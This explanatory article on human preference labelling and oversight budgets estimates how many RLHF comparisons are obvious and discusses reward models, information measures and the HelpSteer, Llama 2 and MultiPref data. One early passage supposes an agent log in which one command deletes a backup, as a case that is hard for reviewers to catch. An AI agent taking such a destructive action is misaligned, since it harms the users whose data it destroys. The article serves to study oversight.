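# How much human oversight of AI is spent on comparisons with obvious answers

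## What makes a comparison obvious, and where human judgement is used

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text, but their developers also pay people to judge what the models write and do. For example, one person picks the better of two answers to the same question, while another reads the log of an AI agent's work and decides whether the agent broke a rule. Developers use these judgements to train models, check their safety and measure how good they are. The labels, hours or money available make up an oversight budget, and some of it goes on questions whose answers almost anyone could have guessed beforehand. The size of that share depends on the unit used to measure it. An easy comparison and a difficult one each use one label, but the easy one may take ten seconds and the difficult one half an hour, so most of the labels can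 go to obvious comparisons even when most of the hours go to difficult ones.

### Where the judgement goes

Much of the published evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices. A developer has a model write two responses to a prompt, such as "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" A person, called an annotator, reads both and picks one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response, with chosen responses scoring higher than rejected ones. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model links the gap between two scores to the probability of a choice. The developer then adjusts the original model until it writes responses that the reward model scores highly.

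The chosen response only has to be better than the other one, not correct, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. Annotators often also rate how much better it is, but developers commonly reduce that rating to a win or loss before training the reward model, so a large difference and a near-tie can end up with the same label. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor for this work costs about $500,000. The work also has to be repeated, because labels work best on responses from the current family of models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, presents one of the largest public collections. It has 40,476 pairs and required three to five annotators for each, which implies at least 121,000 labels.

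Safety review also uses human judgement, but reviewers usually judge one item instead of comparing two. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model do something it should refuse, and reviewers decide whether each attempt worked and how harmful the result was. Reviewers also read transcripts of conversations and of agents working with files and tools. As with comparisons, some verdicts are far easier than others. For example, a non-expert can recognise a flat refusal of a crude request, but it may take several experts to judge a long agent log in which one command out of four hundred deletes a backup.

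People also judge models in evaluations, which measure what a model can do. Visitors to the public site Arena vote between two models' answers in much the same layout that annotators see, with a button for a tie. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* reports that Arena reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within about eight months of starting to sell such tests to companies. Other evaluations use questions that specialists write and check by hand before any model answers them.

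### Four kinds of comparison

A comparison is obvious if nearly every competent judge would quickly give the same result, and would give it again on a second look. For example, if a user asks how many metres there are in three kilometres, a response that gives 3,000 is obviously better than one that declines to discuss politics. Researchers sometimes plant such items. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of what people think of advertising inside chatbot answers, includes a question with a checkable answer to catch annotators who are not paying attention.

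In an equivalent pair, no difference between the responses matters, so the choice is arbitrary. For example, two polite emails decline the same meeting, but one opens with "Thanks for the invitation" and the other with "Thank you for the invite".

A hard comparison has a better answer, but finding it takes skill, time or checking. For example, two tidy Python functions might both merge a shop's customer records, while one silently drops every customer without a postcode. An annotator who runs both on a test file will find the fault in ten minutes, but one who skims the code will probably miss it.

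In a contested comparison, careful judges disagree because their tastes or values differ. For example, a user's brother wants to borrow money for the third time, and one response recommends lending it while the other recommends a kind but firm no.

Obvious pairs should produce near-unanimous labels. The other three look much the same once they are reduced to votes, as the example below shows. Suppose three annotators judge each pair independently and must pick a side. The probabilities in the second column are invented for illustration, and the other figures are calculated from them.

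| Kind of pair | Chance that one annotator picks the favoured side | All three agree | Two against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 97% | 91% | 9% |
| Hard | 80% | 52% | 48% |
| Contested | 70% | 37% | 63% |
| Equivalent | 50% | 25% | 75% |

If three people judge a pair and split two to one, the pair was probably not obvious, but the split gives little evidence about which other kind of pair it was. A unanimous vote doesn't prove that the pair was obvious, because three people choosing at random would all agree a quarter of the time.

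Real data have the same ambiguity. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had people judge 120 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. Near-equivalent pairs would produce that pattern, but so would hard pairs in which one annotator spotted a flaw and the other missed it. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the causes of opposed choices in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The most common cause was how long an answer should be, a matter of taste, which played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24% respectively. These figures leave out many equivalent pairs, because the researchers had first dropped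 pairs that drew only ties or slight preferences.

Bad instructions can also make annotators disagree. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) list task wording and interface design among the sources of disagreement, alongside ambiguous material and differences between people. With few annotators, it is often impossible to tell which source is responsible. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a paper on labelling hateful posts, acknowledges that a two-to-one split among three annotators could reflect a real difference over what counts as hateful or one person misreading the post.

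Further work can distinguish equivalent, contested and hard pairs. If the same people judge a pair again a week later, their choices will vary if the pair is equivalent but should mostly stay the same if it is contested. If they get more time or a way to check, they should move towards agreement on a hard pair. Using more annotators also helps, but it costs more. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, and few training datasets have close to that many ratings per response.

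### Four ways to measure obviousness

The easiest measure to collect is preference strength, the annotator's own rating of how much better the chosen response is. HelpSteer3 annotators chose among "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction, or marked that neither response was valid. These ratings record how large the gap is, not how easy it was to find, so "much better" does not necessarily mean obvious. The annotator who ran both Python functions will call the sound one much better even though the comparison was hard. Groups of annotators also use the scale differently. In HelpSteer3, those working for the vendor Scale AI tended to give firm ratings, while those at a second vendor, Translated, who handled languages other than English, hedged more. Wang and colleagues suspect the two groups were trained differently, though they allow that the second group may have had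 easier prompts, with smaller differences between the answers.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a test on HelpSteer3 of whether a strong rating predicts what another person would choose. The researchers held back one annotator's judgement at a time, kept the cases in which the remaining annotators agreed on a winner, and checked whether the missing judgement favoured the same response. It did in 96.35% of cases where the others' ratings averaged 1.5 or less on a three-point scale, and in 100% where they averaged 2.5 or more. The perfect score is largely a product of how NVIDIA had filtered the data. Its team kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and discarded the pair if those three spread over more than two points. If two annotators rate one response "much better" (a 3), anyone who prefers the other response is at least four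 points away, so a pair with those three ratings could not have been in the test. Only two ratings of "slightly better" (a 1) leave room for a dissenter.

People may also hold a preference less firmly than they report. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people chose between AI responses and then explained their choices. On 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. In 91% of those trials, they did not notice the switch, or at least did not object. This makes a single confident choice weaker evidence than it seems, though it does not prove that they had no preference, since the page showed only one response and some of the explanations still fitted the original choice.

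Agreement between annotators gives a measure of how obvious a comparison is that doesn't rely on one person's judgement. Projects usually report it as kappa, a statistic that is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa depends heavily on which data the project removes before calculating it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, had a kappa of 0.489 on the raw labels. Dropping outlying ratings and widely split pairs raised it to 0.843, and dropping pairs whose ratings averaged out near zero raised it to 0.878. On its own, the last figure makes the comparisons look far more clear-cut than the annotators found them.

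Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which two crowd workers agreed with each other and two screened experts agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, which would have looked settled with labels from only one group. Some of these conflicts may be due to chance, since two people who are guessing will often agree, but that is another reason not to treat two matching labels as proof that a comparison is settled.

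A repeat test measures whether people make the same choice when they judge the same comparison again. Such tests are rare in preference data, mostly because they require paying for the same label twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an October 2026 study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, includes a small one. Participants compared two answers to their own past queries, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

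| First rating | Same response preferred on repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These figures were measured on a tiny sample. If the comparisons are treated as independent, a standard 95% interval runs from about 60% to 84% for "much better" and from about 41% to 74% for "slightly better". The true uncertainty is probably wider, since all the judgements came from only ten people. So the study cannot establish that strong preferences are steadier than weak ones, though that is plausible. About a quarter of the "much better" choices were not repeated after three days, although some of those may have changed to "about the same", which does not count as agreement here, rather than to the other side. A model had screened the pairs for large differences in how they used memory, so the answers were not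 nearly identical. On this evidence, a "much better" rating does not reliably show that a comparison was obvious, at least where the judgement is as personal as it was here.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on separate occasions. The annotator presumably had no preference to measure. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of one group's harm ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that consistent ratings can mislead, because an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test while answering a different question from the one the developer asked.

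The last of the four measures is the predicted margin. A model scores both responses before any person sees them, and the gap between the scores is used to estimate how easy the choice will be. Most schemes for saving labels depend on this measure because it is the only one that needs no human label for each new pair. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, an automated judge matched people's decisive choices 72.4% of the time overall. Agreement rose from roughly chance when the judge's margin was under two points to 87.0% when it passed ten, which still left about one in eight of those confident predictions wrong.

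The margin is much worse at finding contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small margins picked out the pairs that divided annotators, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Their margins were as wide on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs where everyone agreed. Reward models trained to predict the spread of opinion as well as its average did better, scoring up to 0.65, which is still modest. A wide margin is evidence that the model clearly favours one response, but people may still disagree about which is better.

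### Obvious to a person, obvious to a model

A choice that seems obvious to a person can also be hard for a model to predict. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes 291 pairs on which a participant had called one answer much better. Given the same memories, the study's GPT-5.2 judge predicted the participant's choice 58.1% of the time and an off-the-shelf reward model 52.9%. Always guessing the answer written without memories would have scored 55.0%. The participants' choices were not fully repeatable, so no predictor could have come near 100%, but the judge only slightly beat this baseline and the reward model fell below it.

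A comparison can be obvious to a person but not to the model being trained. If a reward model scores a confident falsehood above a correct answer, an annotator can correct it in five seconds, and that label may be among the most useful of the day. A label that takes the same five seconds is much less useful if the reward model already ranks the two responses correctly by a wide margin. The annotator sees only the responses, so they can't tell which case it is.

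## What one judgement can teach

Statisticians have several measures of how informative a label is, and all of them start from the probability that a person will choose one response over the other.

### From scores to probabilities

The Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the basis of the standard reward model, turns the gap between two scores into that probability:

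P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2.2 gives 90% and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. The developer trains the reward model to give scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula assumes that gaps add up. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by one, A must lead C by two. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, checked this on 15,001 Arena votes comparing 32 AI models. Inconsistent gaps accounted for 4.2% of the variation between pairs, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone. The assumption is slightly false, but a single score per model still described the votes almost as well as a separate percentage for every pair.

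The assumption can fail badly in individual cases. In an example adapted from Xing, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because C's faults are easy to see next to B but hard to see next to A. With 100 votes on each pair, A collects 120 wins and B collects 128. The fitted model therefore ranks B first because of its large margin in the one obvious comparison, even though a majority prefers A in both of the subtle ones.

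### Entropy and Fisher information

Entropy measures how unpredictable a label is. If p is the probability that A wins, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none.

Fisher information measures how precisely a label lets us estimate the score gap, and it can be calculated from the training updates. Each label pushes the predicted gap towards the observed choice by an amount equal to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. If the model gives A a probability p of winning, the push is 1−p when A wins and p in the other direction when B wins. Squaring each push and averaging by how often it happens gives the Fisher information, p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which simplifies to p(1−p).

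| Chance that A wins | Score gap | Entropy (bits) | Fisher information | Labels needed to match one at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.0099 | 25 |

The last column compares Fisher information. By that measure, about 25 labels on 99% pairs provide as much information about a score gap as one label on an even pair. Nearly all the information in a 99% pair comes from the one time in a hundred that the person picks the less favored response.

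*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. It also shows that p(1−p) is only one of two parts of the formula for a whole reward model. The other is how far apart the two responses are in the features the model uses to score them. Two almost identical emails have a p close to 50%, but their features barely differ, so a label on them teaches the model very little.

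A learner that keeps asking about pairs with an obvious winner can get stuck. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) analysed a simplified case with one terrible response and two good ones. If the good responses score 10 and 8 and the terrible one scores 0, a label comparing the two good responses carries over 2,000 times as much Fisher information as one comparing the best with the worst. They studied a method that always compares the current model's response with one from an older model that nearly always writes the terrible response. With these scores, their proof gives a chance of at least 1 in 64 that the learner will still be short of the best policy after 11,000 comparisons.

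They also found the reverse problem in another method, which kept comparing two equally bad responses and almost never tried the good one. Those labels were as unpredictable as a coin toss, so they had the highest possible entropy, but they didn't help show which response the model should write.

### Ignorance and chance

A prediction of 50% can mean that the model has not learned what people prefer, or that people choose at random. The prediction's entropy is one bit in both cases. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, warned that an algorithm that picks questions by entropy alone can keep picking ones whose answers are just noisy.

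*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) found a similar flaw in a popular method for teaching robots what people want. The paper proved that the method's scoring rule gives the highest score to a question whose options are identical. In practice, the method tended to produce questions with nearly identical options, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which few people could answer reliably.

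One remedy is to train several reward models on the same task, for example from different random starting points, and see whether their predictions differ. Researchers call such a group an ensemble. Houlsby and colleagues used a formula that turns the differences into an expected information gain:

expected information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

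Three pairs show how it works.

| Ensemble's predictions that A wins | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Half 95%, half 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 bits |

When every model makes the same prediction, the label can't favour one model over another. This is true when they all predict 95%, and also when they all predict 50% and the label is hard to guess. When half the models predict A and half predict B, one label gives strong evidence about which half is right. If the person picks A, the odds go from even to 19 to 1 in favour of the models that predicted A. Uncertainty about which half is right, measured as entropy, falls from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, and the difference is the 0.71 bits in the table.

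A pair on which the reward models disagree may still be easy for a person to judge. Suppose a user asks for a summary in under fifty words, and one response has 45 words while the other has 300 and four headings. Half of the reward models have learned to favour long, well-formatted answers and strongly prefer the wrong response. An annotator can see at a glance which response is right, and that judgement may teach the models more than any other in the batch.

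Bıyık and colleagues interpret the formula as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when giving it. It therefore favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence. Robots that used it learned faster in simulations than robots that used the older method, and people found its questions easier. They also subtracted a penalty for each question, such as the time it takes to answer, and proved that under this criterion the robot should stop asking once every remaining question's penalty exceeds the information it is expected to provide. The person running the project has to choose how many bits of information a minute of answering time is worth.

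### Pairs whose winner is settled

Developers have borrowed criteria that statisticians used to choose informative experiments long before reward models existed. D-optimal design picks the comparisons that most reduce the overall uncertainty in a model's parameters. G-optimal design reduces the uncertainty of the least certain prediction. Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimal design.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that these criteria measure how wide the uncertainty is but not where it lies. Suppose a model estimates that the score gap is between 1 and 5 for one pair and between −0.5 and 0.9 for another. The first range is much wider, so G-optimal design would select that pair. But that whole range is above zero, so A almost certainly wins. Only the second pair's winner is still in doubt. The p(1−p) factor in Shen and colleagues' version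 gives less weight to lopsided pairs, but it does not account for whether the winner is settled.

Zhao and Jun instead rank pairs by how much each pair's range would have to shrink to exclude zero, calculated as half the range's width minus the size of the estimated gap. The first pair gets 2 − 3 = −1, so it needs no more labels. The second gets 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so it is the one to ask about.

The savings can be large in theory. Zhao and Jun considered d unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except one, whose gap ε is much smaller. The G-optimal method keeps requesting labels for every pair until the closest one is decided, so it needs on the order of d/ε² labels. Their method drops each pair once its winner is clear, and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 labels against 200, leaving out constants and logarithms. Zhao and Jun chose this example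 to make the contrast sharp. In real data, a label on one pair usually gives some information about others, which should narrow the difference.

The method also trained consistently more accurate reward models than five alternatives on existing human labels from a public Anthropic dataset. D-optimal design did well early on and then stalled, while always choosing the closest call started slowly and eventually caught up. In a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, the closest-call strategy used its labels on the hard pairs, which all resembled one another, so the model did not learn enough to predict many of the easy ones with confidence.

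The objection is sound if the aim is to get the winner of every pair right, but that can take a very large number of labels. Zhao and Jun assume that no pair is an exact tie, and the number of labels needed to settle a pair grows with one over the square of its gap. A gap of 0.01, where people split almost evenly, would take on the order of 10,000 labels. If the two answers are equivalent, nearly all of those labels would be wasted. Developers also train models on the size of the scores, not just on which is higher, so narrowing a wide range can be useful even when the winner is clear. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model improves the final chatbot.

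### When a judgement is wasted

A judgement is wasted for training when the model could already predict it correctly or when the answer is arbitrary. If the models are right about the table's all-95% pair, a judgement on it is wasted because they could already predict it. A judgement on the all-50% pair is wasted if people really are choosing at random, since the answer is then arbitrary. A judgement on the summary with a word limit is not wasted in either way, even if the annotator answers quickly.

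The definition depends on the model and the time, so a label that corrects a reward model in January may be wasted on its successor in June. When people disagree about a pair, the split in opinion is real, and a developer may want to know about it. But a reward model that gives each response a single score can't record why people differ, so past a certain point more labels on that pair will teach it very little.

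An obvious pair and an equivalent pair each waste one label, but the equivalent pair can waste more of the annotator's time. Judging an obvious pair whose answer the model already predicts takes a few seconds, but a conscientious annotator may spend several minutes on an equivalent pair, looking for a difference that isn't there.

### Confident and wrong

The word "correctly" makes the definition hard to apply, because a developer who has not yet asked a person can only go by the model's confidence. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model sometimes scored the wrong response higher, by as much as 20 points. Under the formula, a model should be wrong about once in 500 million comparisons with a gap that size. A reward model trained on graded preferences made 35% fewer errors, none by more than 2.5 points, though the two models may not have used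 the same scale.

A model's confidence is still useful despite such errors. *CAMEL* (2026) found that a judge model's errors were mostly low-confidence ones, while its correct predictions tended to have wide margins. The comparison used training examples, and the pattern may be weaker on new ones. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, found no method that was best in every setting. In the two models it examined most closely, predicted probabilities were off by less than 10 percentage points on average. An error of that size matters a great deal when the predicted probability is near 0 or 1. If A wins only 89% of the pairs in which a model gives it a 99% chance, a label on one of those pairs carries about ten times the Fisher information that the model's prediction implies.

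Ensembles have the same weakness, because an expected gain of zero means only that their members agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that the errors of more accurate models were more alike. Reward models built from the same language model and the same labels have even more in common, so they probably share more mistakes.

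An ensemble can also count its own errors as randomness in the data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble on artificial data that had almost no noise in one region but followed a pattern there that was hard to learn. The models all missed the pattern in much the same way, so the ensemble reported little uncertainty about its own predictions and attributed the errors to noise. The task was to predict numbers, not preferences, but the same failure in a reward model would make a pair with a learnable answer look random.

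People's votes can mislead in the same way. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard because the responses are close from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. In Xing's model, the score gap reflected in people's choices is the true gap multiplied by how much attention they pay to the difference. Suppose the true gap is 4, so that a careful judge would choose the better response 98% of the time. If hurried annotators pay only a twentieth as much attention, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and they choose it 55% of the time. Fisher information about the true gap shrinks with the square of attention, so each of their labels provides very little information. By Xing's formula, identifying the better response with 95% reliability would take more than 80 labels from hurried annotators, but only one from the careful judge.

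The faulty Python function could easily produce votes like these. A developer who saw a near-even split might dismiss the pair as arbitrary, or pay for more quick votes, when the pair needed one annotator who would run the code.

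## How many preference labels are obvious

To count obvious comparisons directly, a developer would have to time annotators on each pair and have them judge it again later. The large public datasets include no such repeat test, so estimates rely on preference strength and agreement between annotators. For general chat data, these estimates range from about 15% to 40% of labels. The percentage is probably lower when both responses come from strong, similar models. The share of annotators' time spent on obvious comparisons is less certain.

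### Strength ratings in the HelpSteer datasets

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used the same three strengths of preference as for HelpSteer3 and did not let annotators call a tie, because they wanted them to look harder at small differences. They scored each preference from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better"), with a positive sign if the second response won and a negative sign if the first did. They then averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair and rounded the result.

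They dropped 10% of pairs because even those three ratings differed by more than two points. Of the remaining pairs, 22% averaged to zero and 33.3% to "slightly better". One response was preferred in 78.1% of them, which leaves about 45% rated "better" or "much better".

The standard deviation of the ratings shows how that 45% divides between "better" and "much better". The standard deviation was 1.72 and the mean was 0.065, so the average squared rating was 1.72² + 0.065², or 2.96. A "slightly better" pair has a squared rating of 1, a "better" pair 4 and a "much better" pair 9. The "slightly better" pairs contribute 0.33 to the average, so the other two groups contribute 2.63. Since those two groups make up 44.8% of pairs, about 28% of all pairs must be "better" and 17% "much better".

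| Result | Share of kept pairs | Share of all pairs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped for wide disagreement | – | 10% | Reported |
| Averaged to zero | 22% | 20% | Reported |
| Slightly better | 33% | 30% | Reported |
| Better | 28% | 25% | Inferred |
| Much better | 17% | 15% | Inferred |

Nobody could vote for a tie, so under these rules three ratings average to zero only if two people call one response slightly better and the third calls the other slightly better. In the bottom three rows of the table, which make up about 70% of all pairs, all three retained annotators chose the same side, although a fourth or fifth annotator may have dissented on some of those pairs.

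Most of the "much better" pairs were probably obvious. The annotators also scored each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and in 93.4% of these pairs the scores differed by three or four points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people gave both ratings. The "better" pairs are harder to classify. Some will have had a clear winner, while others will have depended on a detail an annotator had to look up, such as a wrong date. Counting only the "much better" pairs as obvious gives 15% of all pairs, and including the "better" pairs raises this to 40%.

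HelpSteer3-Preference, the larger dataset that followed in 2025, has stronger ratings in its general, science and code subsets, where they cluster around "better" in each direction, with fewer pairs in the middle. In the multilingual subset, the ratings peak near zero, as they did in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations, vendor training and easier multilingual prompts, but neither seems to fully account for the ratings across HelpSteer2-Preference and the four HelpSteer3-Preference subsets.

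| Data | Vendor | Source of prompts | Ratings peak near |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Zero |
| HelpSteer3, general | Scale AI | WildChat | Better |
| HelpSteer3, science | Scale AI | WildChat | Better |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Better |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Zero |

ShareGPT is a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT before April 2023 and chose to share, and WildChat is a larger, later collection. Both patterns appear in labels from Scale AI's annotators and in comparisons that use ShareGPT prompts. Scale AI may have changed how it trains annotators between the two projects, or code responses may be easier to tell apart than chat responses.

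The number of obvious comparisons depends partly on which models a developer pairs, too. The HelpSteer3 responses came from 17 models, ranging from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters, and the two responses to a prompt always came from different models. When the smallest model is paired with the largest, one response will often be clearly better. But if all the subsets drew on the same models, the choice of models can't explain why the multilingual ratings differ from the others.

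The HelpSteer3 paper plots these distributions without printing the shares, but its standard deviations imply a minimum share of pairs rated "better" or "much better". In the general subset, the average squared rating was about 4.17. The squared rating is at most 1 for pairs rated zero or "slightly better" and at most 9 for the rest, so at least 40% of pairs must have been "better" or "much better". The same calculation gives at least 40% for science, 34% for code and 24% for the multilingual subset. It assumes that the published figures describe the rounded ratings, as they do in HelpSteer2-Preference. The real shares can be well above these minimums. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the method gives a minimum of 25%, but the real figure is 45%.

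### Llama 2 and the effect of better models

Most public datasets cover a single point in time, but *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows how the mix of clear and close comparisons changed as a model improved. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches while repeatedly retraining its chat model. Annotators rated each chosen response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Over the 14 weeks, the share of "significantly better" ratings fell and the share of near-ties rose sharply.

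Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the model's progress, since annotators increasingly had to choose between two good responses. The prompts also changed, because Meta asked annotators to move from simple requests to more complex ones and deliberately collected more long conversations. Harder prompts could have moved the ratings in either direction, because they leave more room for one response to fail but also make a failure harder to spot.

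The paper charts the ratings for each batch, but it also reports how often Meta's reward models agreed with the annotators at each level of preference strength. The figures below are for each reward model on its own test set.

| Test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
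| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

These numbers put an upper limit on the share of "significantly better" pairs in the test sets. On the helpfulness set, accuracy was 80.7% for those pairs and 63.2% on average. Their share is highest if every other pair was a near-tie, with an accuracy of 54.7%. If p is the share of "significantly better" pairs, then 80.7p + 54.7(1 − p) = 63.2, so p = (63.2 − 54.7) / (80.7 − 54.7), or at most about 33%. For safety, the same calculation is (64.5 − 55.3) / (94.3 − 55.3), or at most about 24%.

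Both limits assume that the averages count every test item equally. The safety data allow a check of this, because Touvron and colleagues also sorted those comparisons by whether each response was safe. Only the chosen response was safe in 18% of them (where the reward model's accuracy was 94.3%), both responses were safe in 47% (56.9%), and neither was safe in 35% (59.9%). Weighting the accuracies by these shares gives 64.7%, close enough to the reported 64.5% for rounding to explain the difference.

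The true shares were probably well below these limits. If the other helpfulness pairs were spread evenly over the three weaker ratings, only 11% would have been "significantly better". An even spread is impossible in the safety set, because those three ratings alone would average 65.8%, above the reported total, so more of the safety pairs must have been close calls.

The full dataset probably had an even smaller share of strong preferences than the test sets. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch, so every batch has equal weight in the test sets, even though the first had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. Near-ties were more common in the final three batches, which supplied 45% of all the comparisons.

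The reward model also made mistakes on pairs with a strong preference, picking the wrong response in about one in five of the "significantly better" helpfulness pairs.

### Two more datasets

In MultiPref, four people judged each pair and could choose a tie, a slight preference or a clear one. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) report in *ResponseRank* that 26.3% of the labels were ties, after they removed pairs with very long texts. In one experiment, they matched each annotator's clear preferences with the same person's slight ones, which left 33.1% of the non-tied labels without a partner. Slight preferences were more common overall, so clear ones must make up at least a third but less than half of the non-tied labels, or between 25% and 37% of all labels. This fits the range from HelpSteer2-Preference.

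*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study of chatbots that remember their users, has 821 usable judgements. For each participant, the researchers ranked 100 pairs of responses and kept the 15 with the largest differences in how they used memory. Even after that screening, participants called one response much better in only 35% of judgements. They called one slightly better in 47% and the two about the same in 18%. In the three-day retest, participants failed to repeat about a quarter of their "much better" choices.

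The responses in the HelpSteer datasets, Llama 2 and MultiPref came from models that are now well out of date. If the trend in Llama 2 holds, a developer who compares two responses from a current model should get a smaller share of obvious pairs than those datasets contain. Pairing a strong model with a weak one would raise the share again.

### Labels that people dispute

Disagreement among annotators limits how large the obvious share can be. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, meaning that they chose opposite winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it. Such pairs are very unlikely to be obvious, unless someone chose the wrong response by mistake.

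The HelpSteer2 figure comes from the helpfulness scores that annotators gave each response, not from a direct choice between the two. The direct choices in HelpSteer2-Preference produced a similar result. About 30% of those pairs had no agreed winner, made up of the 10% that the team dropped and the 20% whose preference scores averaged to zero.

Refusals may explain part of the gap between MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of diverging pairs by hand and found that 16% of the MultiPref cases involved a refusal on safety grounds and 20% involved a choice between two different refusals. They found neither in HelpSteer2. MultiPref also combined crowd workers with experts and always used four people, which gives disagreement more chances to appear.

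Annotators in both datasets often disagreed about style. Length was the leading cause, and formatting played a part in 20% of the MultiPref cases and 32% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Personal taste, for instance in a recipe written as a nonsense poem, contributed to 14% and 22%, and vague requests, where each response answered a different reading of the question, contributed to 20% and 22%. The percentages overlap because one pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues attribute more than three quarters of the disagreements at least partly to style, complexity or vague prompts, so most of these pairs look contested, not just badly labelled.

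Other labels may not record a preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated very similar items more than once, on scales of up to 100 points. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people scored, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, they differed by that much in 35.7% of 673 cases. The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem because it includes similar prompts that differed in how harmful they were. Among prompts with the same meaning, 29.2% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

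The researchers then examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given inconsistent scores to the same exchange. They judged that in 25 of these the person had no real preference, as with the annotator who gave a routine greeting three very different scores. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot and thought of a different consideration the second time. The researchers chose only inconsistent cases, so these counts help explain why ratings change but don't show how often they do.

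When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent PluriHarms annotators, the majority view of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators rated content 13.2 points more harmful on average, so the errors did not cancel out.

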